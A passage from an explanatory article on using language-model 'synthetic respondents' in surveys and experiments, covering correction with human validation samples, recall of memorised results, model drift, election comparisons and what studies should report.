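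The correction removes the bias, but the result is more precise than the 200 human answers alone only if the model predicts individuals well enough. The human answers alone have a standard error of 3.5 points. If the model was wrong about 28 of the 200 people, the corrected figure has a standard error of 2.6 points, as precise as a survey of about 370 people. If it was wrong about 60, the standard error is 3.8 points, and the city would have had a more precise estimate without the model.

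Researchers can avoid this loss by giving the model less weight:

weighted estimate = ȳ + λ ( f̄_N − f̄_n )

Here ȳ is the average human answer, f̄_N is the model's average for the 5,000 synthetic residents, and f̄_n is its average for the 200 real ones. With λ = 1, the formula is the same as the first one, and with λ = 0 the model has no influence. In the case with 60 errors, the best λ is about 0.41. The estimate is then 48.8%, with a standard error of 3.2 points, which is as precise as a survey of about 240 people.

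Adding synthetic answers to human ones has brought modest gains on real data so far. Hullman and colleagues describe a study that added 100,000 predicted decisions in moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones. The combined data were at most as informative as 11,275 human decisions. Another study used 100 human answers from each of two large social surveys and gained up to 14%. When estimating a simple average with a very large synthetic sample, the effective number of human answers can grow by at most a factor of 1/(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between the model's and people's individual answers. The digital twins in the 19 preregistered studies had an average correlation of 0.20, which would make 1,000 people at most as informative as about 1,042.

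Ludwig and colleagues got better results when they used 250 labels from human experts to correct a model's labels for the topics of 5,000 bills in the US Congress. The corrected estimates were nearly unbiased and more precise than estimates from the 250 labels alone. But a bill's description states its topic, so labeling it is easier than predicting a person's view of a tram line from their age and education.

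### When the correction fails

The correction assumes that the model makes the same errors, on average, in the validation sample as in the rest of the data. If the 200 residents are a random sample of the city and answer the actual question about the tram, this assumption holds, and it doesn't matter whether the model recalled findings or simulated people.

Correcting a model's answers with a validation sample fails when researchers save money by using published answers to other questions as that sample. Suppose a model overestimates trust by 2 points on well-known questions, because it partly remembers the results, and by 12 points on new ones. Subtracting 2 points from its answer to a new question still leaves the estimate 10 points too high. If the researchers measured the 2-point error on dozens of well-known questions, it will also seem precise, making the corrected estimate look more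 reliable than it is.

Researchers can fix this by drawing the validation questions at random from the questions they need to answer, as Manning and Horton did with their games. The validation sample must also represent the population being studied, or be reweighted to do so, because errors measured on students or online panel members may not hold for pensioners who never go online. Even a correct procedure can give a wrong result in any one sample, because 200 people give only an estimate of the error. Hullman and colleagues ask whether researchers who have enough human answers to estimate the errors reliably still need the synthetic ones.

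### Adding predictions to an experiment

Experiments suit this approach because the researcher controls who receives which treatment. Van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, propose treating a model's predictions as an extra measurement beside the human data. One of their methods applies the correction separately to the treated group (1) and the control group (0):

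effect = [ S̄₁ + (Ȳ₁ − S̄₁*) ] − [ S̄₀ + (Ȳ₀ − S̄₀*) ]

Ȳ is the average human answer in a group, S̄* is the model's average prediction for the same people, and S̄ is its average prediction for additional cases without human answers. If the model exaggerates how strongly people react to a message, the exaggeration appears in both S̄₁ and S̄₁* and cancels on average. The estimate of the average effect is unbiased if the additional cases come from the same population, treatment is randomly assigned, and the predictions don't use the participants' answers.

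*Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package* (2026), van Loon and Kanopka's guide to their software, gives a budget example in which adding model predictions does little to reduce the need for people. A researcher has $5,000, and each participant costs $5 and each prediction one cent. Without predictions, the researcher could recruit 1,000 people. In the best design with predictions, the researcher still recruits 970 and spends the remaining $150 on predictions for 7,500 additional cases. The expected standard error falls from 0.060 to 0.043, a large improvement for $150. But the data are invented, and the code implies correlations of roughly 0.6 to 0.8 between predictions and answers, far above the 0.20 for the digital twins.

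Data that are easier to obtain may also make the model unnecessary. *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* (2026) describes an application on a technology platform where predictions from users' past activity added little beyond a measurement of the same outcome taken before the experiment. It also warns that using poor predictions without calibration can make estimates less precise than using no predictions.

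### Small groups and change over time

Models have the least to recall about people who are hard to recruit, such as members of small minorities, for whom some researchers hope synthetic respondents can stand in. Much of what models have learned about these people may come from outsiders. Hullman and colleagues cite an experiment in which models answered open questions as members of various groups. The answers tended to resemble what outsiders expected of a group more than what its members said about themselves.

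Published tests show larger errors for smaller groups. FlowingData's *Real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025) quotes an American test in which the average error for the main demographic groups was about 8 percentage points. The error was as high as 15 points for Black respondents on disapproval of President Trump, and about 30 for Pacific Islanders. Polls interview few Pacific Islanders, so part of that 30-point gap may come from error in the human data. A correction based on the whole population won't fix such errors. A researcher who can recruit 100 members of a small group can simply report their answers.

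Recall is most misleading when the purpose is to track change, because the figures a model remembers are old. Telling the model to answer as of a certain date doesn't reliably control which information it uses. Ludwig and colleagues gave GPT-4o the first half of each of 10,000 descriptions of bills, and it completed 344 of them word for word. When told to ignore everything after the bill's introduction, it still completed 330. With news headlines, a similar instruction raised the number of word-for-word completions from 60 to 73.

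A synthetic trend can also come from changes in the model. Ludwig and colleagues cite a study in which the same prompt to GPT-4o gave different results from month to month, although OpenAI had announced no change. Deliberate upgrades cause the same problem. When Verasight gave its digital twins more information and a newer model, their answers became more accurate on the 2026 congressional vote and less accurate on Trump's job approval. Someone comparing results before and after the upgrade could mistake either shift for a change in public opinion.

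Keeping the answers stable doesn't solve this. *Consistently Wrong* (2026), a post on CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, describes a survey on plant-based meat that Jahn, Klinke, Guhl and Murr, from the research centre that runs the blog, repeated in three weekly waves. They collected three human samples and generated 21 synthetic ones with ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini, totalling 11,648 respondents and 123 variables. They checked how often results from one wave recurred in another, and how often synthetic results agreed with human ones.

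| Sample | Consistency between waves |
|---|---|
| Synthetic, whole batch from one prompt | 0.59 |
| Synthetic, respondents generated one after another | 0.75 |
| Synthetic, varied personas first, then expanded | 0.86 |
| Human | 0.87 |

The best synthetic method was almost as consistent as the human samples, but agreement with people stayed below 0.50 in nearly all synthetic conditions. A company that repeats its synthetic survey and gets the same result therefore learns very little about its customers. Recall could add to this false reassurance, since a model that returns a stored answer will return it again when the survey is repeated. Demographics and broad preferences were fairly stable, while the relationships between variables were less so.

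### Is a poll a measurement or a forecast?

Whether synthetic respondents could replace a survey altogether depends partly on the survey's purpose. In *Frontiers in Making up People*, the computer scientist Ben Recht (2026) asks whether a poll is a measurement or a forecast. A forecast predicts something that people can later count, such as the votes in an election. A measurement requires something that already exists and has a quantity, and it is less clear that "public opinion" does. Recht sees nothing wrong with using a model to make a forecast without asking anyone. He considers language models excellent at prediction and thinks the academic dispute is about measurement.

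The distinction is blurred in practice. Pollsters also adjust their results with models, because they can't get truly random samples and many people don't respond. Silver Bulletin's *AI polls are fake polls* accepts that these adjustments can greatly change a result, but argues that adjusting real answers is still different from predicting what a poll would have found. A purely synthetic poll contains no new human answers that could contradict the pollster's expectations.

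Elections let us compare both methods with an actual count. In 14 Senate races in 2026, the typical error in the margin between the two parties was 8.3 points for synthetic data and 6.4 for polling averages from the same day, according to Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*. Fourteen races are few, and the result again favours Verasight's own business. Value surveys have no equivalent count. The only check on a synthetic estimate of how many Germans trust strangers is another survey of Germans, so the estimate is best understood as a forecast of that survey. If synthetic samples replaced the survey, nobody could tell when the forecasts were wrong.

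Several survey organisations decline to use synthetic polls. Pew Research Center does not simulate public opinion with AI, its methods chief Courtney Kennedy says in *Pew Research warns AI-generated polling and fake respondents threaten survey accuracy* (2026). Pew's own tests found that digital twins estimated public opinion poorly. The poll aggregator FiftyPlusOne explains its refusal in *Why 50+1 isn't collecting "synthetic polls"* (2026). Verian, a survey company, sees some useful applications but argues that democratic decisions need the views of real citizens. That argument would hold even if the simulations were accurate, because a survey also gives people a say.

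Labels matter because readers can't tell simulated responses from human ones. The news site Axios had to correct a story that presented simulated results from the company Aaru as the views of American adults (Tangermann, *Chat, Who's Gonna Win the Election?*). AAPOR's *Proposed Code for member review* (2026) would reserve the words "poll" and "survey" for data that come mainly from people, and would require researchers to identify every AI-generated case.

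### What a study should report

Few studies contain enough information to separate recall from simulation. Hullman and colleagues cite a review of 53 studies that compared models with human participants, only one of which tested the models on new scenarios. A reader can judge a synthetic sample much better if the study reports the following:

- **Model and cutoff:** the exact version, the dates of the runs, the stated training cutoff and whether the model could search the web. The study should also include the full prompts and say how many others the researchers tried, since a different prompt can reverse a result.
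- **Publication status:** whether the items were public before the cutoff and, separately, whether the results were. For a repeated question, this includes the date and value of the last published result.
- **Baselines:** the accuracy of last year's figure, of a table of answers by demographic group and of the model's direct estimate without any simulated respondents.
- **Recall probes:** whether the model can supply the wording of the items and the group's results, with refusals counted separately from wrong answers.
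- **Human checks:** how many people answered the same questions, how the researchers recruited them, and whether they fixed the prompts before seeing the answers. The study should give the synthetic result with and without correction, next to the result from the human answers alone.
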